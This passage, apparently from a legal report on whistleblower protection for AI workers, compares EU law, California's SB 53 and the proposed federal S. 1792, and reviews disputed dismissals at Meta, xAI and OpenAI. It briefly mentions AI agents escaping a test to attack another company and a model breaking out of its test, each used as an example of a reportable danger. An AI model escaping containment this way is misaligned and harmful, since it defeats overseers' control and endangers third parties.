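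The tool was open for eight months before Article 87 protected the people who reported through it. When the tool opened, Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) gave August 2026 as the date legal protection would begin. The Commission's page on the tool gives no figures on reports received or their outcomes. The directive requires member states to send the Commission yearly statistics, if they have them, but only on reports to national authorities.

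### The engineer in Dublin

If the engineer in the test case worked in Dublin, she would need to rely on Article 55(1)(d) of the AI Act. It requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for each such model and its physical infrastructure. A model is presumed to be in this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. The duty has applied since August 2025, but providers have until August 2027 to comply for models they put on the market before August 2025.

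An employee of an Irish subsidiary can report its American parent company. The AI Act covers any provider that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. The Whistleblower Directive also protects reports about another organisation that the reporter deals with through work.

If the contractors could reach the weights of a model already on sale in Europe, she would have a strong case. The act doesn't define "adequate", but she would need only reasonable grounds to think that 40 unnecessary logins fell short of that standard.

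But the model in the test case is unreleased, and the act does not cover research, testing or development done before a provider places a model on the market, so the company could argue that Article 55 does not yet require it to protect the weights. SB 53 is clearer on this point because it expressly requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights.

She has several possible answers. If the company plans to launch the model in Europe next month and keep it in the same storage, a breach is very likely, which is enough under the directive. Article 55 also requires providers to reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, which suggests that some duties begin before release. And leaving finished weights within reach of contractors is hard to describe as research or testing. A court might reject all these arguments and still protect her if she had reasonable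 grounds to think the directive covered her report.

She should also check what else the accounts give access to. If the same storage contains users' conversations, the weak access controls may breach EU data protection law, and the directive covered such breaches long before Article 87 took effect.

A whistleblower's best option for reporting outside the company is probably the European Commission's AI Office, because only the Commission enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model and, since August 2026, fine the provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under California's SB 53.

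### What the code of practice adds

Until the EU has a formal standard, the AI Act lets companies use a code of practice to show that their security is adequate. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

The Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. In its safety and security chapter, signatories commit to protecting their models against theft and unauthorised access throughout the models' life cycle. Each must set a security goal that specifies which attackers it intends to withstand, including insiders. The life-cycle commitment would help the engineer because it applies even before a model goes on sale.

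Measure 8.3 of the same chapter asks signatories to promote a healthy risk culture. Its examples include telling workers about the company's whistleblower policy every year, publishing the policy online or otherwise making it easy to find, and not retaliating against workers who give authorities information about systemic risks. Because these are only examples, a signatory can claim to have a healthy risk culture without following all of them. Google and Mistral signed the code in 2025 and xAI signed this chapter, but none of the three had published a policy comparable to OpenAI's by June 2026. Meta refused to sign the code.

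A company that breaks a commitment in the code doesn't automatically break the AI Act. The engineer should therefore report inadequate cybersecurity as a breach of Article 55 and cite the code as evidence of what the company itself considered adequate.

### One policy, different rights

OpenAI adds an appendix for EU staff to its Raising Concerns Policy, so two colleagues who find the same flaw can have different rights under the same document:

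| | Engineer in Dublin | Engineer in San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| People covered | Also former staff, applicants, shareholders, suppliers and people who help a reporter | People who currently work for OpenAI or provide services to it |
| Unclear law | Protection for good-faith reports even if it is uncertain whether or how EU law applies | No specific promise |
| Identity | Explicit consent before anyone beyond authorised staff learns it, unless the law requires disclosure | Sharing on a strict need-to-know basis |
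| Meeting with Compliance | On request, within a reasonable time | No specific promise |
| Media disclosure | Possible protection in limited circumstances | No stated exception to the ban on leaks |

The promise about unclear law is especially useful to the Dublin engineer, given the doubt over unreleased models. But OpenAI's summary of the rules on going public could mislead her. It states that the law may protect someone who has reported "internally and/or to a competent authority" without result. Under the directive, an unanswered internal report alone isn't enough. An employee who followed OpenAI's wording and went to a newspaper after reporting only to Compliance could lose her protection, unless she met one of the other conditions.

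The appendix also omits the directive's deadline for feedback. OpenAI's policy sets no deadline for responding to an AI safety concern, but if the concern also reports a breach of EU law, the engineer is entitled to feedback within about three months.

OpenAI applies the appendix in member states where it has 50 or more employees. The directive applies that threshold to the duty to run an internal reporting channel, not to its ban on retaliation. An employee in a smaller European office may therefore have more protection than the policy suggests. OpenAI's additions for India and Korea mainly concern harassment complaints and would do little to protect someone who reports exposed model weights.

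## The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The United States has no general counterpart to the EU's Whistleblower Directive. Congress has protected private-sector workers one industry or one kind of wrongdoing at a time, so an American engineer who reports exposed model weights depends mostly on the law of her state. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792, 2025) would give her a federal right to protection for reporting that weak security could let someone steal an advanced AI system, whether or not the weakness breaks a law. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, introduced the bill in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It was still pending in November 2026.

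### The federal gap

The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers only government employees (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). Private-sector workers rely on narrower laws. One protects railway workers who report "hazardous safety or security conditions" (Bullock and Arnold of LawAI, 2025, *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*), but no such law exists for AI companies.

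Two federal laws protect financial whistleblowers, but a worker can end up without a claim under either, as Paul Somers did. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), he lost his claim under the Dodd-Frank Act because it defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the SEC, and he had complained only to his managers. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act does protect internal reports, but it required him to file a complaint with the Labor Department within 180 days of his dismissal, and he had not.

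Neither law would help most security engineers, because poor protection of model weights is not in itself securities fraud. Section 4701 of title 10 of the US Code may protect some of them. It forbids defence contractors to punish employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Vincent reports in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (2026) that the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four frontier AI companies in 2025. An engineer at one of those companies could try to use this law, but she would have to explain how a theft of weights endangers public health or safety.

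### Weak security as a ground of its own

S. 1792 would protect two kinds of report. One concerns an "AI security vulnerability", which the bill defines as "any failure or lapse in security that could potentially allow" a person, including a foreign entity, to acquire emerging AI technology "by theft or other means". The other concerns an "AI violation", which means either of the following:

- any violation of federal law, including rules and regulations, that is related to the development, deployment or use of AI or happens during it;
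- a failure to deal properly with a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security that arises from the way someone develops, deploys or uses AI.

The discovery in the test case closely fits the bill's definition of a security vulnerability. Contractors' credentials give access to the weights of an unreleased model, and that lapse could let someone take the weights. The engineer doesn't need to find that the company broke a law or a promise, estimate how many deaths a theft might cause, or prove that anyone has touched the files. It also doesn't matter that the model is unreleased, whereas under the EU's AI Act that could defeat her report.

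The security ground would cover the engineer's first message to her manager, even though he had not yet ignored it. The danger ground might not protect a worker that early, because she has to report a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger. Suppose a researcher discovers in the morning that a model can help design a weapon and tells her manager in the afternoon. Nobody has failed to respond yet, so on a strict reading her warning is not about an AI violation, though a court might well avoid that result.

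The definition has limits, because it covers only the acquisition of "emerging artificial intelligence technology". The bill defines this as an artificial system whose performance, complexity or autonomy matches or exceeds what people generally consider state of the art at the time of the vulnerability. Common commercial products with AI inside them, such as word processors, don't count. Applied to some likely reports, the definitions give these results:

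| What the worker reports | Protection under S. 1792 |
|---|---|
| Contractors can copy the weights of the company's best unreleased model | Yes, as a security vulnerability |
| Contractors can copy the weights of a much older and weaker model | Probably only if the report also shows a violation of federal law or an ignored danger |
| Outsiders can read a forum where staff discuss how they build models | Uncertain |
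| An intruder could alter a model but not copy it | Only as a violation of federal law or an ignored danger |
| AI agents could escape a test and attack another company | Only as a violation of federal law or an ignored danger |

The forum resembles the one a hacker entered at OpenAI in 2023. Bullock and Arnold read the bill as covering the theft of "algorithmic secrets" as well as weights. The sponsors probably intended that, but a company could argue that someone who steals a description of a training method has not acquired emerging AI technology, because the description is not itself a system with a level of performance. Aschenbrenner's memo at OpenAI covered both, so the weights alone would probably have been enough to bring it under the bill.

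The state-of-the-art threshold could also cause disputes. A company whose model is slightly behind the leaders could deny that it qualifies, although a thief could still misuse it. The threshold rises as models improve, so a model that qualifies one year may not qualify the next. Congress could avoid most of these problems by protecting reports about any model whose theft could cause serious harm.

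### Who may report, and to whom

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. Sayidali and colleagues say a later version added contractors, but the 2025 text already includes them. California's SB 53 leaves contractors out, so a contractor who notices that his login gives him access to the model weights would gain more from the federal bill than an engineer on staff would.

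His protection is less certain if a staffing agency pays him. The bill defines an employer as someone who pays a covered individual for work done for that same employer. The AI company doesn't pay him directly, so it could argue that it isn't his employer under the bill. The agency does pay him, but it doesn't run the storage system. The definition of a covered individual also leaves out job applicants, unpaid researchers and people who help a whistleblower, although EU law protects them.

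A worker could report to a regulatory or law enforcement agency, the US Attorney General, or any member or committee of Congress. She could also report to a supervisor, or to someone else working for the employer who she reasonably believes can investigate or deal with the problem. Somers would not have lost under this bill merely because he told only his managers. Aschenbrenner sent his memo to board members, and a company might argue that an outside director does not work for it. But directors can order an investigation, and it would be odd if a report to those who oversee the company counted for less than one to a line manager.

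Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* says that whistleblowers need to show only good faith, not that anyone has broken the law. The bill's wording is a little stricter. It would protect a worker who turns out to be wrong only if she reasonably believed that the conduct was a vulnerability or violation, so sincerity alone would not be enough.

The bill protects a "lawful act" of reporting. The word "lawful" could matter to an engineer whose evidence is in confidential files. Federal trade secret immunity covers people who report a suspected violation of law, but the security flaw she found may not violate any law. The company could then argue that she disclosed its secrets unlawfully and so lost the bill's protection. She could answer that Congress would not have included security flaws among the things to report to the government if describing one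 were unlawful. The bill would protect her better if it extended the immunity to every report it covers.

### The complaint and its deadline

Under the bill, a worker who suffers retaliation would first file a complaint with the Labor Department. These complaints would follow the procedure and burdens of proof in section 42121(b) of title 49, a law written for airline workers who report safety problems. Those burdens are essentially the two steps of the contributing-factor test that the California Supreme Court applied in Lawson's case.

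The airline procedure also lets the department order an employer to provisionally reinstate a worker if an investigation finds reasonable cause to believe her. The order stays in effect even if the employer contests the findings. Provisional reinstatement could be worth more than a large award to someone who, like Murray, waits years for a final ruling.

If the department has not issued a final decision within 180 days, and the worker did not cause the delay in bad faith, she can sue in federal district court. Either side can request a jury trial. The bill requires her to sue within six years of the retaliation, or within three years of when she learned or should have learned the important facts, but never more than ten years after the retaliation.

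The six-year limit applies to the lawsuit, which a whistleblower can bring only after filing a complaint with the department. The airline procedure gives her 90 days from the retaliation to file that complaint, and the bill doesn't set a different deadline. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes the six years as the period for filing a claim, and a whistleblower who relied on that description could lose her case. An engineer who spends four months looking for a new job before calling a lawyer could be too late, much as Somers was under Sarbanes-Oxley.

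The bill also leaves unclear what a worker must prove in court. It applies the contributing-factor test to complaints at the Department of Labor but, unlike Sarbanes-Oxley, doesn't repeat it for lawsuits. A company could argue that a worker who sues must meet a harder test and prove that she would have kept her job if she had not reported. Courts might reject that argument, but Congress could prevent it by adding a sentence that applies the contributing-factor test to lawsuits.

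### Remedies and contracts

A worker who wins would be entitled to her job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensatory damages, including the costs of the case and reasonable attorneys' fees. The department or the court could also order any other appropriate remedy.

Suppose the engineer earned $300,000 a year, was out of work for a year after her dismissal, and then spent a year in a job that paid $200,000 before she won. If a court deducts what she earned elsewhere, her back pay would be $300,000 for the first year and $100,000 for the second. The bill would double that total to $800,000 before interest. The bill doesn't specify whether back pay includes shares that would have vested in those two years, which at an AI company could be worth more than the salary. If the shares count only as compensatory damages, she could recover their value, but it wouldn't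 be doubled.

These remedies are much clearer than those of SB 53, since lawyers disagree about whether a whistleblower can recover damages under SB 53. The federal bill also bars employers from using a contract, company policy or condition of employment to take these rights away, including any agreement that would force the worker into arbitration or mediation before she seeks relief.

Bullock and Arnold consider the ban on waivers one of the bill's main strengths. OpenAI promised in 2024 not to enforce its exit agreements, but this didn't change the law that had allowed it to propose them. Courts might already refuse to enforce such agreements against a genuine whistleblower, but fear of a lawsuit can still keep her silent.

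S. 1792 would make gagging clauses unenforceable but would not forbid companies to write them. The SEC's rule goes further, because a company can violate it through the wording of a contract. Under the bill, an AI company could keep a broad confidentiality clause in its agreements and face no penalty, and an engineer who had never heard of the bill might obey the clause. Congress could require companies to state in the agreement that staff may report to the authorities.

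### What counts as a substantial and specific danger

LawAI's main argument for the bill is that new technology often develops faster than the law. Bullock and Arnold give the example of Napster, a music file-sharing service that started in 1999. Nobody knew at first whether it was legal, and the courts were still settling the question for similar services in 2005. Bullock and Arnold also imagine an AI company whose tests show that its new model can plan cyberattacks that would cause tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. The company adds safeguards that its own staff think users can easily get around, releases the model, and misrepresents the test results in public. After a disaster, a prosecutor might find that the company had committed a crime, but an employee who reported the conduct beforehand could not be sure it was a violation.

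Her report would probably not meet SB 53's threshold for danger either, since the damage is far below $1 billion and people would direct the attacks. The report has a good chance of meeting the "substantial and specific danger" standard. Sayidali and colleagues note that federal whistleblower law has used that standard for decades, and that courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak.

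Courts have already applied the "substantial and specific danger" standard to other whistleblowers. Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, lost her job after telling a newspaper that the force had too few officers. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), the Federal Circuit considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen, and how serious it would be. A danger that could cause harm only under improbable conditions would not qualify.

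If the model could help make weapons, the engineer could fairly easily show that the harm would be serious. Showing that it was likely would be harder, because someone would have to obtain a contractor's password, find the weights, copy them unnoticed and put them to a dangerous use. The company could call each step unlikely, and a court might agree that the whole chain was speculative. The separate security ground is therefore very important. It requires only a flaw that "could potentially" allow a theft, so she would not have to prove what a thief would do next.

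The standard leaves a gap for other kinds of AI risk. Bullock and Arnold accept that it will probably not protect reports about highly speculative future harms. A researcher who fears that models will become uncontrollable in five years would struggle to describe the danger as specific. Sayidali and colleagues use the Hugging Face attack as an intermediate case. An employee who had seen that a model could break out of its test could have described a specific weakness in a specific system, even though no such attack had happened yet.

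### Secrets, unfounded claims and missing incentives

The bill addresses companies' fear of losing trade secrets by protecting only reports made within the company or to the government. It would not protect an engineer who went to a newspaper or a watchdog group, even if every official had ignored her.

Reports to the government also carry some risk. The bill allows the engineer to describe an unfixed flaw to any of the 535 voting members of Congress, but it has no rules on how they must store her report, who may see it, or whether they must conceal her name. A senator's office may be less secure than the AI company. The sponsors could reduce this risk without removing the right to approach Congress, for example by creating a secure channel whose staff have experience with stolen technology.

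A company might also worry that the security ground is too broad, because security engineers report flaws every week and many of those flaws "could potentially" contribute to a theft. Almost everyone on the security team would make a protected report within a month of joining, and could later blame a dismissal on it. But the bill protects a worker only from punishment for the report. An employer that keeps ordinary records of poor work should be able to show that it would have dismissed her anyway, although proving this by clear and convincing evidence may be expensive. Under the airline procedure, the department can also make someone who files a frivolous or bad-faith complaint pay up to $1,000 towards the employer's legal fees, though that sum would deter few well-paid engineers.

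Bullock and Arnold found no substantial opposition from industry in June 2025. Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the policy writer Dean Ball, both usually wary of AI regulation, had reacted favourably to whistleblower bills such as SB 53. A ban on retaliation places little burden on an honest employer because it doesn't require the company to test a model, delay a release or file paperwork.

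The SEC has awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 whistleblowers since 2012, an average of about $5 million each. This has been cited as evidence that insiders provide valuable information even in a well-regulated industry. The comparison is weaker support for S. 1792 than it seems, because the SEC pays people to come forward and this bill would not, as Legal 500 notes. An engineer with several million dollars in unvested shares would still be taking a large financial risk, and she would receive double back pay only if she proved retaliation.

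Sayidali and colleagues call Grassley's bill, S. 1792, the strongest federal proposal, but they think no current proposal addresses everything that keeps AI insiders quiet. The bill's text supports that criticism. It doesn't require companies to set up an anonymous channel, tell staff about their rights or respond to reports. It also doesn't require any agency to investigate a reported security flaw. The Labor Department would examine only how the company treated the person who reported it, so an engineer who reported that contractors had access to model weights could win her case while they still had that access.

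### The bill in Congress

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced a companion bill in the House. It has one Republican and six Democratic co-sponsors, according to the American Institute of Physics page *AI Whistleblower Protection Act of 2025*. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, endorsed the proposal in a statement published by Senator Coons's office (2025), saying that employees have first-hand knowledge of practices that may endanger national security.

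The Senate bill went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions rather than the Judiciary Committee, which Senator Grassley chairs. Grassley's office reports in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that twenty-two groups wrote to the labor committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, in support of the bill.

Grassley then tried two ways around the committee. In one, he and Chris Coons, a Democratic co-sponsor, proposed nearly identical protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress treats that bill as essential, so an amendment that gets into the final text is very likely to become law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers were still circulating possible additions to the bill at the start of December. The additions it describes concern chip exports, which had become urgent after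 a scandal at Nvidia. The whistleblower amendment had to compete with them, and Congress had not yet decided whether to include it.

In late September Grassley also asked the Senate to pass S. 1792 by unanimous consent. This procedure is fast, but any single senator can block it, as CBS News explains in *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans*, an article about a different proposal. Legal 500 reports that Grassley's attempt failed but doesn't name an objector or give a reason. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, but it is unclear whether Grassley's was one of them. Because one objection is enough, the failure shows little about how the Senate would vote.

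### The Obernolte-Trahan drafts

On 4 June 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a 269-page draft of a much larger proposal, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft included whistleblower protections (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). Sayidali and colleagues were more reserved about these protections than about Grassley's bill, and called the draft a substantial step forward only "to an extent".

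The draft would also require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and undergo two independent audits a year, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). An engineer who found a breach of these new federal duties could report it as a violation of federal law, and S. 1792 would also protect that report.

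But for three years, the draft would override state laws on the development of AI models. Trahan's office said these would include SB 53, California's frontier safety law (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The engineer could lose SB 53's special protection if the override reached its Labor Code provisions. Section 1102.5 would probably survive because it applies to all employers, and it covers reports of federal violations as well as state ones. How much protection she lost would depend on whether the federal framework required companies to protect unreleased weights as explicitly as SB 53 does.

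Two software industry groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. This suggests that its whistleblower terms did not greatly trouble them, although they may have accepted the terms in return for the limits on state law. Lieu opposed the draft, and he and the other leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". The two sponsors of the House whistleblower bill therefore disagreed about the main package that might have included similar protections.

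The draft was later split into separate bills. The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, and Obernolte hoped in September that the House could vote on a combined package in December. By the end of November, Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and considering going ahead without Obernolte. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that her version would override only state AI laws less strict than the federal one. SB 53's protections would then have a better chance of surviving. The reported changes also include broader incident reporting and new audits, but none concerns whistleblowers.

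### Reports from the companies themselves

Congress is also considering a bill that would make AI companies tell the Pentagon about their security. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed S. 5601, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, in autumn 2026. It would apply to companies with defence contracts for AI worth $100 million or more, subject to other conditions. According to Vincent, they would have to report their security measures, who has access to model weights, and any unauthorised access or theft. They would have to confirm at least every 90 days that the information was still accurate. They would also have to report stolen weights within 72 hours, and a serious vulnerability within seven days of finding that it was material.

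S. 5601 is a reporting law, and its main provisions don't give the engineer a right to sue over her dismissal. But it could make Section 1102.5 and the federal trade secret immunity much easier for her to use. If her company told the Pentagon that only 30 employees could access the weights, when 40 contractor accounts could too, she would be reporting a false statement to the government as well as a weak control.

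The bill could make life harder for whistleblowers by encouraging companies to monitor their staff more closely. S. 1792 would complement it by forbidding companies to punish whistleblowers for what they report.

Any of these bills that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Grassley will lose his committee chairmanship, but three of the Senate bill's six original sponsors are Democrats, so one of them could take the lead. President Trump, who dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax" in September, could still veto the bill. If the sponsors reintroduce it, they could replace the 90-day deadline and state the burden of proof for lawsuits.

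## Three disputed dismissals at Meta, xAI and OpenAI

Attaullah Baig, Devin Kim and Ryan Beiermeister each criticised their employer's security or safety and later lost their jobs. Baig is suing Meta, and Kim is suing xAI and its owner, SpaceX. Beiermeister, who worked at OpenAI, is not known to have sued. No court has found that any of these companies retaliated, and most public information about the two lawsuits comes from the plaintiffs' complaints.

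### Baig and access to WhatsApp's user data

Baig joined WhatsApp as head of security in 2021. According to his complaint, as summarised in *Breaking Down the WhatsApp Whistleblower Lawsuit* (Hendrix, 2025), he ran a red-team exercise, a simulated attack, in September 2021. He says it showed that about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to users' personal data and could move or steal it without leaving a trace. A 2020 order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, already required Meta to tighten its privacy controls and came with a $5 billion penalty (Bloomberg Government, *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing*).

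In October 2022, Baig says, he told WhatsApp's senior leaders about six failures:

- WhatsApp had no complete list of the user data it collected.
- It had no complete list of the systems that stored the data.
- The 1,500 engineers had access without a business reason.
- Nobody monitored who looked at the data.
- WhatsApp had no round-the-clock team to detect breaches.
- Attackers took over about 100,000 accounts a day, and WhatsApp did too little to stop them.

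The unrestricted access and missing monitoring closely resemble what the engineer in the test case found. She has one advantage over Baig, because her company's logs record who opened the files. But Baig has more legal support, because several laws protect personal data. He could cite California's privacy act, the EU's data protection law and the FTC order, whereas few laws besides SB 53 and the EU's AI Act require a company to protect model weights.

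Baig alleges that his managers then retaliated for two years with worse performance reviews, micromanagement and sabotage of his projects. He began writing to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in January 2024. In one letter, also addressed to Meta's general counsel, he accused the central security team of falsifying reports to hide decisions not to fix the risk of data theft. He later reported Meta to the SEC and told Zuckerberg he had done so. Meta dismissed him soon afterwards, in February 2025. It denies retaliating and says it dismissed him for poor performance.

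### Using a law on investor fraud to report weak security

Baig sued in federal court in September 2025 under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The act protects employees of listed companies who report what they reasonably believe is one of the following:

- mail, wire, bank or securities fraud;
- a violation of an SEC rule;
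- a violation of another federal law against defrauding shareholders.

Weak security is not on this list, so a security engineer has to connect the flaw to something the company told investors, or should have told them. Since 2023 the SEC has required listed companies to disclose material cybersecurity incidents and to describe in their annual reports how they manage cybersecurity risks. An engineer who reports a flaw may be protected if they say it makes this description false, but may not be if they don't mention investors. The SEC adopted these rules after Baig's October 2022 meeting, so he could not have been reporting a violation of them then.

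Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler dismissed the former WhatsApp security head's suit against Meta on 23 March 2026 but let him file a new version. She held that he had not sufficiently alleged that he reported violations of the SEC's cybersecurity disclosure rules, or facts that would amount to securities or wire fraud, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader's Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026). He had also argued that the flaws were failures of internal controls, but the judge found that his reports did not relate to internal accounting controls, as Gina Kim (2026) reports in *Meta Ends WhatsApp Security Head's Retaliation Suit For Now*. Accounting controls keep a company's accounts accurate and are separate from the controls that limit who can read a user's messages or contacts.

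In September, after Baig had revised his complaint, a judge let part of the suit continue because Baig had plausibly alleged that some of his reports accused Meta of violating SEC rules (Berg, 2026, *Meta Trims But Can't End Cybersecurity Pro's Retaliation Suit*). In October Meta asked the court to dismiss the suit permanently, arguing that the fourth version of the complaint still failed to show that the managers responsible for the alleged retaliation knew about those reports (Eslinger, 2026, *Meta Wants Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Suit Axed For Good*).

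The judge rejected that argument on 27 November. Meta and three executives must face the claim because Baig plausibly alleged that they knew about or suspected his protected reports (Eslinger, 2026, *Meta Must Face Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Retaliation Suit*). In those reports, he accused Meta of misleading investors about its privacy programme. Baig's suit originally named five executives, including Zuckerberg.

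At this stage a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would support a claim. Baig must still prove them, and Meta has yet to present its evidence. More than a year after he sued, the parties had argued mainly about whether the law covers what he reported and about who knew of it.

If an engineer at a listed AI company writes only that 40 contractor accounts can reach the model weights, a court may treat her message as an ordinary security report. She would be better protected if she added, truthfully, that the company claims in its annual report to limit such access to a few employees. Sarbanes-Oxley generally won't protect an engineer at a company whose shares are not publicly traded, even if private investors have put billions of dollars into it.

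### Kim and the presentation he did not give

Kim joined xAI in 2024 and within months was leading the team that built research tools for post-training, when developers shape a model's behaviour after its initial training. His complaint concerns AI safety rather than security. He says he repeatedly warned executives that xAI was releasing its chatbot Grok without adequate testing or safeguards. He says this "virtually guaranteed" that the company would commit unlawful acts, from encouraging discrimination to helping spread weapons of mass destruction.

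Most of Kim's allegations concern his supervisor, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba. Kim says that xAI founder Elon Musk had ordered proper safety testing and that Ba ignored those orders. Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?* reports that, according to the complaint, Ba told Kim that "AI will kill us all anyway" and said he would rather release an unsafe model than a poorly performing one. Kim also accuses Ba of misrepresenting figures about a model called Grok Code 1 to avoid an audit required by EU rules, until Musk intervened.

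In mid-September 2025, Kim was preparing to present his safety findings and recommendations to the company's leadership. He says that before he could, Ba called him into his office and told him they should "go [their] separate ways". LatestLY's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sued by Former Engineer Over Grok Safety Whistleblowing Claims* reproduces a 3 October post on X in which Kim wrote that September had been his last month at xAI. The post confirms the month but not the exact day, which could matter if the parties dispute how close the dismissal was to the presentation. Kim also praised the systems his team built, and xAI could cite the post's friendly tone as a sign that he left on good terms, though people looking for new work rarely criticize their last employer in public.

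Kim sued in a California state court on 9 June 2026, three days before SpaceX planned to list its shares. Channel NewsAsia's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* (2026) reports that he claims retaliation and wrongful discharge under state law, and that neither company immediately commented. He wants compensatory and punitive damages and a declaration that the companies broke California's whistleblower laws. No ruling is publicly known.

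California law suits him better than Sarbanes-Oxley. He waited almost nine months to sue, so the 180-day deadline for filing a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint with the Labor Department would have passed. The federal law offers reinstatement, back pay and compensation but no punitive damages. It also didn't cover xAI in 2025, when the company was private. If a listed company owns xAI and includes it in its accounts, xAI's staff can use the federal law.

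But section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code requires a suspected violation of law, and much of what Kim predicted had not happened yet, so xAI could argue that he was warning of future violations rather than reporting one. His claim about the audit is more definite, but section 1102.5 refers to state and federal statutes and to local, state and federal rules, not to EU law. His strongest ground may be discrimination, since California and federal law forbid it in many settings. He would need to identify what Grok did that he reasonably thought was illegal.

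An engineer who raised the same concerns at xAI today might have an easier case. Now that SpaceX owns xAI, their combined revenue probably makes xAI a large frontier developer under SB 53. The engineer could report that the company had skipped tests it promised in its published framework, without having to predict what the chatbot would do.

### Beiermeister and ChatGPT's adult mode

Ryan Beiermeister, a vice president at OpenAI, led the product policy team, which writes the rules for using the company's products and helps design their enforcement. OpenAI was planning an "adult mode" that would let adults have sexual conversations with ChatGPT. Beiermeister told colleagues she opposed it and feared it would harm users, according to a Wall Street Journal report republished as Mint's *OpenAI executive who opposed ‘adult mode’ fired for sexual discrimination*. She also thought OpenAI's measures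 against child exploitation material were not effective enough and that the company could not reliably keep adult content from teenagers.

OpenAI dismissed Beiermeister in early January 2026, after a leave of absence and before the planned launch. The company told her the reason was sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". A spokeswoman said that Beiermeister had made valuable contributions and that her departure "was not related to any issue she raised".

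There is less public evidence in this case than in the lawsuits. The Journal's account of Beiermeister's objections relies on unnamed people, and neither side has published the discrimination complaint or the findings of any investigation. She has denied discriminating against anyone, but Mint does not quote her as saying that OpenAI dismissed her for opposing adult mode. The reported facts are compatible with retaliation, a justified dismissal, or an honest mistake by OpenAI about how she treated her colleague.

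If she sued in California, she would first have to show that she made a report the law protects. Sexual conversation between an adult and a chatbot is generally legal, so her objection to the launch itself would probably not qualify. Her remarks about child exploitation come closer to qualifying. Federal law bans child exploitation material and requires online services to report it when they learn of it, but does not generally require them to search for it. A warning that OpenAI's measures were too weak might therefore not describe a violation. It would also matter whether the colleagues she told were among the recipients that section 1102.5 covers.

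### What each would have to prove

Workers who report weak security and those who report a dangerous product must both show that the people who punished them knew or suspected they had made a protected report, and that the report contributed to the punishment. The employer controls most of the evidence in both cases. The laws differ because a security report may come under rules on investors, privacy or the protection of model weights, while a safety report may depend on laws about discrimination, consumer protection or children.

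| | Baig | Kim | Beiermeister, if she sued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected report | Plausible for some reports, according to the court | Depends on which suspected violation of law he reported | Difficult, because the launch itself was probably legal |
| Knowledge | Plausible for Meta and three executives, according to the court | By his account, the man he complained about dismissed him | Unknown, because OpenAI has not said who made the decision |
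| Employer's reason | Poor performance | None made public | Sexual discrimination, which she denies |
| Stage | Claim proceeding, no finding of retaliation | No known ruling | No known lawsuit |

The contributing-factor standard applies both to Baig's federal claim and to a claim under section 1102.5. If either man shows that his reports contributed to his dismissal, his employer has to justify it. xAI may find this hard if Ba gave no reason beyond going separate ways, because a company that recorded no reason at the time has less evidence to show a court.

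Kim's complaint describes a direct link between report and dismissal, because Ba heard the criticism, was its main target, and made or at least announced the decision. Baig worked in a much larger company, where one person might receive a report, another might lower his rating and a third might approve the dismissal. This allowed Meta to dispute for months what the managers knew.

### Timing, earlier reviews and colleagues as evidence

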